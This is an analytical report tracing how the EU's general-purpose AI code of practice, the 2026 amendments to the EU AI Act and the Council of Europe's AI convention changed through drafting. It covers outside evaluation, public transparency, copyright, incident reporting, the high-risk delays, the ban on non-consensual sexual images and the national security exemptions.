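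Providers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside testing might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of advance approval. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory. In December the chairs limited the commitment to two situations. A provider would need outside assessors if it couldn't show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. If it looked for assessors in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own staff and explain why.

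The March draft made outside assessment the default again, and CDT welcomed this though it disliked most of that draft. The final code keeps the default, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model that the provider knows well. In practice, the new model can't score noticeably higher than the reference model on relevant tests or create materially different dangers. A small version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship that outperforms its predecessors generally won't.

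The other exception is for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator. They have to start looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If they still find nobody, they must count the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when they decide whether the model is safe enough. This rule is stricter than the December draft, which required only a justification.

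The final code is narrower in one respect than the third draft, from March. The draft called for independent "risk assessments, including model evaluations", whereas the final code requires only the evaluations. An outside laboratory might therefore test whether a model helps people make weapons without being asked whether the company's overall plan for managing that danger is adequate. CDT had pointed out that the March draft only required outsiders to look at risks the provider itself had identified, and the final code has the same limit.

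The final Code largely keeps the provisions on outside evaluation. It gives providers less room to avoid such evaluation than the December draft did, despite their objections, and it defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend financially on the provider.

### What the public can see

Public transparency became weaker at nearly every stage. The code is built around two documents. A framework describes how a company manages systemic risks in general, and a model report describes one model's risks and the reasons for releasing it. According to CSIS, the first draft suggested that companies publish both.

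The December draft still committed companies to publishing both documents or something similar, but it also contained the clearest evidence of company influence of any draft. In an explanatory box, the chairs wrote that they had revised the commitment after providers complained that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The revision let companies remove sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do little to benefit society, and let them publish the shorter "model cards" that many already released.

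The March draft narrowed the commitment to publishing relevant information "where necessary" to assess and reduce systemic risks. CDT complained that secrecy had become the default. The final code has a similar condition, and companies need to publish only summaries, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would undermine their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for models that are no riskier than a suitable reference model.

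The provider is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. Suppose it finds that its model is unusually good at persuading people, adds safeguards and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could argue that publication would add nothing because the AI Office can check its work. A researcher who wanted to test the safeguards would disagree, but might not know about the finding or the safeguards.

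Publishing a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it. But the December draft already dealt with that risk through redactions, so the risk doesn't explain why the chairs made publication itself conditional.

The AI Office gets much more information than the public does. Signatories must give it their full framework within five business days of approving it, and their full model report by the time they release the model, except for parts that national security law requires them to withhold. Providers had worried that an earlier version of the timing rule would require them to get approval before release, so in December the chairs clarified that the report was due at release, not before. The final text lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version first.

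### Copyright

The first draft had three copyright measures, each with several sub-measures, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Has Been Released* (2024). They covered, among other things, a copyright policy, piracy websites, complaints, and robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated programs what not to collect. The AI Office's survey also lists a measure on documenting data sources and authorisations, which would have helped authors find out whether a company had permission to use their work. The December draft's 11 measures do not include it.

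The December draft asked companies to check datasets they got from others. Companies would seek assurances that the supplier had respected copyright, judge whether those assurances were plausible, and examine random samples of the data if the assurances weren't sufficient. They would also publish a summary of their copyright policy and the names of the programs they used to collect data.

By March the chairs had reduced the 11 measures to six. The Commission said this kept the core in a simpler and clearer form. In *Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI*, the French trade publication ActuIA found the tone less incisive and noted that companies could now decline to act on complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive". That change was modest because the December draft already let companies take steps against frequent unfounded complaints.

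The five measures in the final chapter still require companies to keep a copyright policy, respect robots.txt, avoid piracy sites when they collect data, try to prevent their models from reproducing protected works, and accept complaints. The chapter drops the separate commitment to check datasets collected by others. This matters because a company that buys or downloads such a dataset never visits the original websites and so never sees their robots.txt files. EU copyright law still applies to these datasets, but signing the code no longer commits a company to those specific checks.

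The fall from 11 measures to five exaggerates the change, because merging measures doesn't necessarily weaken them. The rules on collecting data from websites stayed mostly intact, but rights holders lost some of the paperwork that would have helped them prove a breach.

### Changes that drew less attention

The December draft contained many "key performance indicators", concrete tests of whether a company had kept a commitment. One would have given independent evaluators access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The chairs dropped all the indicators in March and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Without the indicators, a company can more easily argue that it has complied.

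Protection for whistleblowers is a clear case of relocation. The December draft had a full commitment on it, including internal reporting channels and a ban on retaliation. The March draft narrowed this to a commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities, and to tell staff each year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports. The final text mentions non-retaliation only in a list of examples of what indicates a "healthy risk culture". The effect is limited in the EU because a directive already protects whistleblowers, and the final text says it leaves that directive intact.

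The requirements for reporting serious incidents, by contrast, became stricter. The December draft required signatories to report "without undue delay" and keep their records for at least 12 months. The final code sets deadlines for a first report and requires signatories to keep records for at least five years.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
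| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Under the final code, companies have to review their frameworks every 12 months instead of every six, or sooner if something happens that calls the framework into question. But the final code also requires them to update the model reports for their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

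### Did companies weaken the code?

There is unusually good evidence that companies weakened the code on public transparency. Providers objected, and the chairs changed the text in the next draft and wrote that the objection was the reason. The same happened when the chairs clarified that model reports are due only at release. In most of the other cases, from fish quotas to trilogues, outsiders have to infer the reason for a change from who benefited.

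The evidence is weaker for the optional risks. The chairs clearly had companies in mind, since they said they wanted to make compliance easy and pointed to existing company frameworks. *Civil society's urgent warning* expressed fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to cut the code down so that more companies would sign. But none of this shows that a provider asked for discrimination to come off the list. The AI Office may also have played a part. In the December draft, it had suggested that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for companies that didn't sign.

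Providers had resisted outside evaluation, and the chairs narrowed the provisions on it in December but widened them again in March. This is evidence that companies didn't get everything they wanted. The procedure for rights-related risks was also restored after civil society and the Act's negotiators objected, although the timing alone doesn't prove that their objections led to the change.

Members of the European Parliament later complained that the drafters had made late changes without consulting them, while most providers had seen the full text. This would be a serious inequality, because only those providers could object to the wording before the Code was published. It can't explain the whole decline in public transparency, because the chairs had already made public disclosure conditional in March, in a draft that anyone could read. Judging from the texts, the complaint seems to apply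 most to the narrowing from risk assessments to evaluations and the demotion of the promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Another late change partly restored fundamental rights to the Code, as the members had wanted.

It is also possible that the chairs would have softened the code even if companies had had no private access. They were writing for a small number of providers that could refuse to sign, and they could learn openly through the drafts what those providers disliked. The workshops may have mattered less than the fact that the code was voluntary.

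### Who signed and what signing means

By August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

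Meta had a point about the code's scope, at least on outside evaluation, which the Act doesn't clearly require. But a voluntary code can ask for more than the law does, and a company that declines to sign keeps whatever freedom the Act allows. Most of the best-known Western developers signed anyway, which suggests either that the concessions worked or that the code was never as burdensome as its critics said. It is hard to tell which without knowing who would have signed the December draft.

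Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company is following the law. The European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act, but according to the chapter, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This difference has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on model providers. The code sets out much of what the AI Office can expect to receive from signatories: the framework, the model reports, the incident reports and, on request, details of the model's design and evaluations. The AI Office can compare what a signatory promised with what it did. For a company that hasn't signed, the AI Office has to start from the more general duties in the Act.

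## The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act

On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, the Commission proposed postponing them and loosening several other rules. As with the corporate sustainability laws, the Commission was asking to weaken rules it had originally proposed. The Parliament and the Council accepted the delay and took machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime. But they reversed some of the Commission's cuts and banned AI apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

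### Why the Commission reopened the Act

The Commission called its proposal the "Digital Omnibus on AI". In the EU, an omnibus is a package that amends existing laws in the name of simplification. The Commission has put forward ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October 2024, EU leaders had asked for a response to two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi.

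The main argument for the delay was that the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards for high-risk systems. Governments were also slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who presented the plan, said it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Commission also wanted to reduce overlaps with other EU laws and make compliance cheaper, especially for smaller companies.

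### Four positions on six items

The final law is stricter than the Commission's proposal on four of the six items in the table, but weaker than the 2024 Act on five. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the negotiators' four-column document, is the source for the positions, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the source for the outcomes.

| | 2024 law | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final law |
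|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | August 2026, or August 2027 for products | Once standards are ready, but by December 2027 or August 2028 for products | December 2027, or August 2028 for products | Same as Council | Same as Council |
| Machinery | Under the Act's high-risk rules | No change | No change | Moved to sector law, with 11 other product laws | Moved to sector law, alone |
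| Registration of systems declared not high-risk | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information | Required, with less information | Required, with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content (systems already on sale) | August 2026 | February 2027 | February 2027 | November 2026 | December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure staff know enough | Governments encourage companies | Governments encourage companies | Companies must support it | Companies must support it |
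| Ban on sexual images without consent | None | None | Added, with child abuse material | Added | Added, with child abuse material |

The Commission proposed that high-risk duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. The dates in the table were the latest the duties could start, and the Parliament and the Council kept only those dates. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that everything was ready, its proposal would have required makers of recruitment software to comply in July 2027, five months earlier than the final law does. The final law makes the longest delay the Commission had proposed certain, but it also gives companies a fixed date to plan for.

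The Commission proposed abolishing public registration for listed systems that companies judge not to be high-risk. Companies would only have had to keep their reasoning on file in case an authority asked. The campaign network European Digital Rights and eight other groups pointed out, in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), that authorities might not have known which companies to ask. The Parliament and the Council restored registration but removed two items from the public entry: the countries where the system is on sale and the company's explanation of why it isn't high-risk.

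Providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Commission proposed giving systems already on sale in August 2026 another six months to comply, and the Council agreed. The Parliament wanted three months, and the two institutions settled on four, with no extra time for new systems.

The Parliament also kept part of the duty on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. The Commission had argued that a single rule for every company didn't work and was a burden on small ones. In the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the responsible committees accepted that strict duties don't suit every company but kept a lighter one. The final law requires companies to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level of it, so a hospital that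 runs a decent course complies even if some doctors learn little.

Other changes drew less attention. The Commission proposed letting many more companies use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to check AI for bias where this was "necessary". The Parliament and the Council accepted the wider group of companies but changed the test to "strictly necessary". The law also lowers the maximum fine for "small mid-caps", which EDRi describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined up to €3 million for breaching the high-risk duties, down from €15 million. The Commission can also no longer give a voluntary code of practice general validity across the EU.

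### The ban on sexual images without consent

The ban came from the Parliament and the Council, which had each added a version to their positions. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) traces it to the previous winter, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated sexual deepfakes in millions of cases, by her account. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

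The difficulty was how to treat general image generators, which can produce such material although their makers don't want them to. Under the final law, a provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- the system is intended to produce the material;
- the system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against this.

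A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. A generator that undresses people in photos whenever someone asks is illegal. A generator with good filters is probably legal, even if a skilled user removes them by modifying the model.

The Council's version had required "effective" safeguards, slightly stricter than the final "reasonable and adequate", because a provider could take every reasonable step and still fail. But the final ban started in December 2026, two months earlier than the Council had wanted. The ban is also much firmer than the code of practice for general-purpose models, under which companies must consider the risk of such images but may rule it out.

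EDRi accepts that the harm is severe but thinks the ban was rushed. It fears that companies will filter out lawful material, including consensual adult content and sexual health information. It also says that the Act already provided for an annual review of its list of banned practices. Caroli adds that other EU and national laws partly covered these images. The worry about filtering is reasonable, since nobody had properly assessed the ban's effects. The annual review was less promising, because it depends on the Commission to propose a change, and the Commission had left the ban out of its own proposal.

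### The dispute over industrial products

The talks nearly failed over AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. An annex to the Act divides these laws into two groups. For products covered by the first group, which included machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component. For products covered by the second, most of the Act does not apply, and the EU has to write similar requirements into each sector's own law. The Parliament wanted to move all 12 laws in the first group to the second. It argued that manufacturers would otherwise face overlapping requirements that cost money without making anyone safer.

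In March the Parliament was asking for weaker rules on products than either the Commission or the governments wanted. On 17 April the Council's presidency reported that "such a radical change" had no support among governments, and warned that it would leave these sectors largely exempt for the foreseeable future (Council of the EU, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026).

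The presidency instead offered smaller concessions, including a narrower definition of "safety component", which it said would "clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk". In case that was not enough, it asked governments whether they could accept moving a few laws, and gave machinery as its example. It had therefore put the eventual compromise in writing before the decisive sessions began.

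The second trilogue, on 28 April, ended without a deal after 12 hours. According to Caroli, Germany played a large part in the events of the following week. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had sided with industry and lobbied other governments and the Commission, over the objections of his coalition partner, the Social Democrats. The Commission, which had firmly opposed the exemptions, began to soften its opposition, and France and Italy moved towards Germany's position. At 4:30 a.m. on 7 May, the negotiators agreed to move the machinery law and leave the other 11 laws where they were.

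Caroli helped negotiate the original Act, so she probably has good sources and may also be attached to its design. EDRi also describes intense pressure from industry and the German government. Neither account shows what Merz said to whom, but the Council moved towards his position within days.

If the talks had failed, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August with the standards unfinished. Governments had told the presidency in February that they wanted to avoid this. The Parliament could therefore withhold agreement to a delay that nearly everyone wanted until governments made concessions on products. Its majority also wanted the delay, which may be why it settled for one law out of 12. According to Caroli, the left-wing groups had concentrated on the image ban and expected the governments and the Commission to block the product exemptions, which they nearly failed to do.

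How much the amendments weaken the rules on machinery depends on the Commission. It must add requirements to the machinery law that give a level of protection consistent with the Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for other products begin. If it does this well and on time, the rules will mostly have moved from one binding law to another, but if it is late, manufacturers will have no equivalent AI rules to follow in the meantime.

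EDRi also objects that machinery law deals with physical safety and may miss problems such as the surveillance of workers. The concern is fair, but the Act separately lists software for managing workers as high-risk, so such software is probably still covered when it runs inside a machine.

The narrower definition affects the products that stayed under the Act. AI that only shortens the wait for a lift is now clearly not a safety component, but AI that stops the doors from closing on someone still is, because the law includes any system whose failure would endanger health or safety. EDRi worries that manufacturers will describe borderline systems as efficiency tools. The recitals present the amendments as preserving the Act's level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with the presidency's stated aim of regulating fewer systems as high-risk.

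### Is a delay a dilution?

The delay counts as dilution whatever the reason, but keeping the original deadline might have protected nobody if companies could not have met it. The German IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the delay inevitable because the August 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

Companies can comply without the standards by working from the text of the Act. But they then have to guess what an authority will consider accurate or robust enough, and may have to redo the work when the standards appear.

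AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have supported companies with guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the law. AlgorithmWatch also co-signed EDRi's paper, so the two papers are not independent assessments. The two groups are probably right that an earlier effort could have prevented the problem, but it is less clear that anyone could still have fixed it in the nine months that remained.

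The strongest objection is that the later dates exempt more systems. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose one company launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and a rival launches a similar one in January 2028. The rival must comply, but the first company can keep selling its tool for years without complying if it doesn't change the design significantly. Under the 2024 timetable, both would have had to comply.

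For such systems, the 16-month delay may amount to a permanent exemption. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, that this rewards companies for launching their riskiest products early. The effect may be smaller because companies update software often, and some updates will count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

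Late standards don't justify this part of the delay. The Parliament and the Council could have postponed the duties until December 2027 and then applied them to everything that had gone on sale since August 2026. That would have given companies time to prepare without giving them an incentive to launch early.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real because the EU gained time without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. Caroli agrees that the core requirements are unchanged in substance, but sees that as a reason to call the outcome reasonably balanced.

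Another delay is possible if the standards are late again. The new dates are fixed, but only a recital calls on the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time.

### Who had time to be heard

The presidency of the Council of the EU defended the speed of the process in *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, a statement that accompanied the governments' position. It said it had worked with urgency so that the Act could apply on time. The negotiators reached a deal less than six months after the proposal, whereas the original Act had taken more than two and a half years. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline they replaced.

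This left little time for outside advice. The EU consults two advisory bodies on such laws. The one representing employers, unions and other civil society groups delivered its opinion on 18 March, five days after the Council had adopted its position and on the day the Parliament's committees voted. The one representing regional and local governments delivered its opinion on 7 May, the day of the deal. The data protection authorities gave theirs in January, early enough for both the Council and the Parliament to use it.

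EDRi says that, in drafting the proposal, the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry, made little use of the advisory forum that the Act had created, and published no robust impact assessment. Soares reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. A researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory also described a consultation with 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society.

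Despite this access, industry got only part of what it wanted. It got the delay, which the Commission had itself proposed, but its push to exempt 12 groups of products succeeded for only one. Civil society groups fought hard to keep the public registration and mostly succeeded. One of them, EDRi, had also urged the Parliament to reject the whole package, but the Parliament adopted the deal on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June.

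### What applies now

Much of the Act already applies, as the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. The rules in the last three rows of the table do not apply yet.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; marking of AI-generated content by new systems |
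| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems on sale before August 2026; the ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products; the new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

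Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the start dates no longer depend on the standards. EDRi expects companies to conclude instead that they can reopen a rule they dislike before it takes effect. The Commission has also proposed loosening the General Data Protection Regulation, partly to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Caroli expects that proposal to matter more for fundamental rights than the AI amendments, and to move more slowly because no deadline is forcing a vote.

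## The Council of Europe convention on AI

Like the tobacco treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding text that governments negotiated over several years, and most of its drafts are public. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union and the Council of the EU, though all 27 EU countries are members. Eleven non-member states also joined the talks: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

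The final convention is weaker than the early drafts on private companies, on national security and in the wording of many duties. The United States and the European Commission had the most influence over it, and each secured an exemption that the other had opposed.

### Who wrote the drafts

Governments, international organisations and outside groups took part in a first committee, which studied the idea of a convention from 2019 to 2021. It recommended a treaty covering AI activities "irrespective of whether these activities are undertaken by private or public actors" (Council of Europe, 2021).

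A second committee began work in 2022, and its chair prepared the early drafts with the organisation's staff. The 46 member states could vote, and non-member states could take part without voting. After the committee finished, the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gave its opinion. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

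The talks started slowly because the EU was still negotiating its own AI Act. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, cites a press report that the European Commission told EU governments in August 2022 to stop engaging in the negotiations. The Commission received a mandate to negotiate on their behalf that November. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute case study that draws on interviews.

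The table compares four versions of the text: the chair's first proposal, *Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022); *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (Council of Europe, 2023); the draft published in December 2023, which included competing options where governments disagreed (Council of Europe, 2023); and the convention itself (Council of Europe, 2024).

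| Subject | June 2022 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same scope as public bodies | Same scope as public bodies | Three options | Each party chooses how to address the risks |
| National security | No exemption, but governments may restrict some rights | No exemption, but exceptions that existing law permits | Four options for an exemption | Exempt |
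| Bans on harmful uses | A list of banned practices | A duty to set up a way of imposing bans | Same as July, but not agreed | A duty to assess whether bans are needed |
| Human review of AI decisions | A right | Not mentioned | Importance recognised | Not mentioned |
| Health and the environment | Duties to protect both | Environment is part of risk assessment | A separate article, with the environment in dispute | Preamble, and a clause on public consultation |

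The June 2022 draft is an imperfect baseline because it was the chair's proposal and governments had not agreed to it. Its list of banned practices included some social scoring and public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, no longer had an article listing such practices, so the list disappeared before governments had seriously negotiated over it. The chair may have been responding to their written comments or expecting them to reject the list.

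Some of the changes strengthened the text. The final convention requires each party to report, within two years of joining, on what it has done, and to have transparency rules that cover identifying AI-generated content. Neither duty was in the June 2022 or July 2023 draft.

### The choice on private companies

The convention binds governments, not companies, so the dispute was over what governments would have to make companies do. Article 3 of the final text works as follows:

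1. Each party must apply the convention to AI that public authorities use, and to AI that private companies use on their behalf.
2. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose.
3. It must declare how it will do this, either when it signs or when it ratifies. It can apply the convention's main duties (Chapters II to VI) to companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures".
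4. It can change its declaration at any time, but it may not use the choice to limit its other international human rights obligations.

Suppose a company sells the same scoring software to a city's welfare office and to a private landlord. The government must make sure people the welfare office turns down can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority, at least where the software could significantly affect their human rights. If the government has chosen to apply the convention's main duties to companies, applicants the landlord rejects get the same protection. If it has chosen other measures, it might only publish voluntary guidelines for landlords.

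Voluntary guidelines could be enough to meet the convention's duty to address private-sector risks. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes this duty as binding but adds that it doesn't necessarily require new legislation and that voluntary measures are acceptable. It also says that the drafters expect governments that choose other measures to develop their approach over time. The article sets no deadline for this.

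According to Hoxtell, governments argued over whether the convention should apply to companies by default. The Commission wanted an opt-out model, in which the convention would apply to companies unless a government exempted them. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted an opt-in model, in which it would apply to companies only if a government chose to extend it to them.

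American negotiators made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only on the public sector. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The administration therefore had little authority to carry out a stricter treaty, even if it had wanted one.

The convention largely adopted the opt-in, but the Commission obtained a requirement that each party declare its choice. Parties that choose other measures must still do something about the risks, whereas a pure opt-in would have let them do nothing. How much this obligation matters depends on whether anyone challenges a government that does very little.

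The United States had no vote and no formal veto, but it got most of what it wanted because other governments wanted it to join. That made it a "pivotal" party in Underdal's sense. Many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, also considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text. They could accept a weak convention because the AI Act would apply in their countries regardless.

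### National security

The United States wanted the stricter treaty, with no exemption for national security. American officials argued that an exemption would let countries that disregard human rights, such as China, join without accepting limits on how their security services use AI.

The Commission could not agree to this. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The United States eventually accepted the exemption because the EU and other states would not change their position.

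The wording of the exemption also became looser in the last months. Three of the four options in the December 2023 draft covered only "essential" national security interests and applied only "if" a government's activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that the activities comply.

With the word "if", a government that broke human rights law could have lost the exemption. It is less clear that a government would lose it by breaking an "understanding". Hoxtell counts the reference to human rights law as a victory for civil society groups, but it was a small one because all four of the December options already contained such a reference. The government is bound by its other human rights treaties in any case.

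According to the explanatory report, the national security exemption does not cover ordinary police work when national security is not at stake. The convention also still applies when a government uses a system with several uses for a purpose other than national security. An intelligence service could use facial recognition to look for foreign spies without applying the convention, but a police force that used the same system to find burglars would have to apply it.

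A separate clause excludes national defence altogether. This exclusion was harder to avoid because the Council of Europe's statute puts defence outside its remit. The July 2023 draft did not include it in the scope article, but that may have made little practical difference.

### What governments have to do

The June 2022 draft required each party to take the necessary measures "in its domestic legislation". Most duties in the final text instead require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. Under the explanatory report, these measures can be new or existing, and can include guidance with no legal force.

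The word "maintain" is reasonable, because a country with a good discrimination law shouldn't have to pass another one for cases that involve AI. But a government with weak rules can also claim they are adequate. Each party must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The Conference of the Parties, where the countries that have joined will meet, can make recommendations but cannot penalise a government for failing to comply.

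Other duties became weaker during drafting. The July 2023 draft would have given people a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system unless this was obvious. Under the final text, governments must "seek to ensure" that people are told, "as appropriate for the context". A government that tries and fails has arguably complied. The duty on bans changed in a similar way. A government can now meet it by assessing whether a ban is needed and deciding that it isn't, and it judges for itself whether a use is compatible with human rights.

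Two changes are examples of relocation. The December 2023 draft had a separate article on preserving health, and some governments wanted it to cover the environment as well. The final text dropped the article and put both subjects in the preamble, which encourages parties to consider them.

The other example is the method for assessing risks. The June 2022 draft required parties to use a method based on a model in an appendix, which the committee had yet to write. The final convention still requires parties to assess and reduce risks but has no such appendix. Instead, in November 2024, the Council of Europe published HUDERIA, a voluntary method it had developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

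A voluntary method has some advantages. Governments that haven't joined the convention can use it too, and about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025. The Council of Europe can also improve it without the agreement of every party, which changing the appendix would have required. But governments can now use quite different methods, or poor ones, which makes their assessments harder to compare.

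### Outside groups and the closed drafting group

Civil society groups had better access before the negotiations than during them. In the first committee, they could speak, submit written comments and join working groups. More than 200 participants joined the committee's public consultation in 2021. Most supported a binding treaty, but they disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly.

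The second committee admitted 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers. They could attend its plenary meetings but not the drafting group, where governments worked on the text. Statewatch quotes a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for the drafting group to be closed so that countries' positions would not become public. According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, the committee never formally decided to close the group, but the secretariat recorded in the minutes that it had.

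Officials similarly told Hoxtell that positions had been leaking and that they thought a closed group would be faster and more candid. They may be right, but observers could not show the drafting group's confidential papers to their own members, and had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Some repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments acknowledged them. Hoxtell thinks excluding the observers went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

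The table compares some of the demands that Hoxtell reports with the final text.

| Demand | Supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same duties for companies as for public bodies | Civil society | Replaced by each party's choice |
| No broad exemption for national security | Civil society | Rejected |
| Bans on unacceptable uses of AI | Civil society | Reduced to a duty to assess the need for bans |
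| Assessments of the effects on human rights | Civil society | Adopted, without a binding method |
| Assessments of environmental impact | Civil society | Moved to the explanatory report |
| A definition of AI in line with the OECD's | Industry | Adopted |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had published its revised definition in November 2023. The explanatory report says the drafters chose it because of the quality of the OECD's work and the benefits of common terminology, so they might have adopted it without any request from industry.

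It is hard to show that the closed drafting group caused the other outcomes. The July 2023 draft came after campaigners were excluded and still put companies and public bodies under the same scope clause. The United States and the Commission also had domestic reasons for the exemptions they wanted, which campaigners could not have changed by attending. The campaigners' absence probably mattered more for smaller points, such as whether a sentence contained "if" or "with the understanding that". An observer who saw that change in time could at least have asked a friendly government to object.

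Hoxtell found that representatives of companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM said little in the talks because they realised early on that the convention would cause them few problems. They expected it to set general principles that national governments would interpret, and companies operating in Europe would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Their attendance fell after the July 2023 draft came out, even though that draft still covered the private sector. In the tobacco talks, by contrast, companies worked hard to influence governments. AI companies may have lobbied at home, however, in ways that the interviews did not reveal.

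### The Parliamentary Assembly's amendments

The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) approved its opinion on the treaty on 18 April 2024 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. In the opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly welcomed the treaty but called its different treatment of companies and public authorities "a significant loophole". It noted that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights already requires governments to protect people from abuses by companies.

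If this argument is right, the loophole probably matters less in Europe than elsewhere. The court can hold any of the 46 member states to those duties, whatever the state declares under the convention. It has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan, which were among the governments that wanted the opt-in.

The Assembly proposed 11 amendments but did not try to remove the choice on companies. It asked member states to apply the full duties to companies voluntarily when they ratified. The amendments would have:

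- limited the security exemption to activities that are necessary and comply with international law, and removed the blanket exclusion of defence;
- required governments to set up a way of banning or restricting harmful uses;
- added articles on health and the environment, whistleblowers and the role of parliaments;
- added human review of decisions, and specified the powers of national oversight bodies;
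- made smaller additions on elections, courts and environmental risks.

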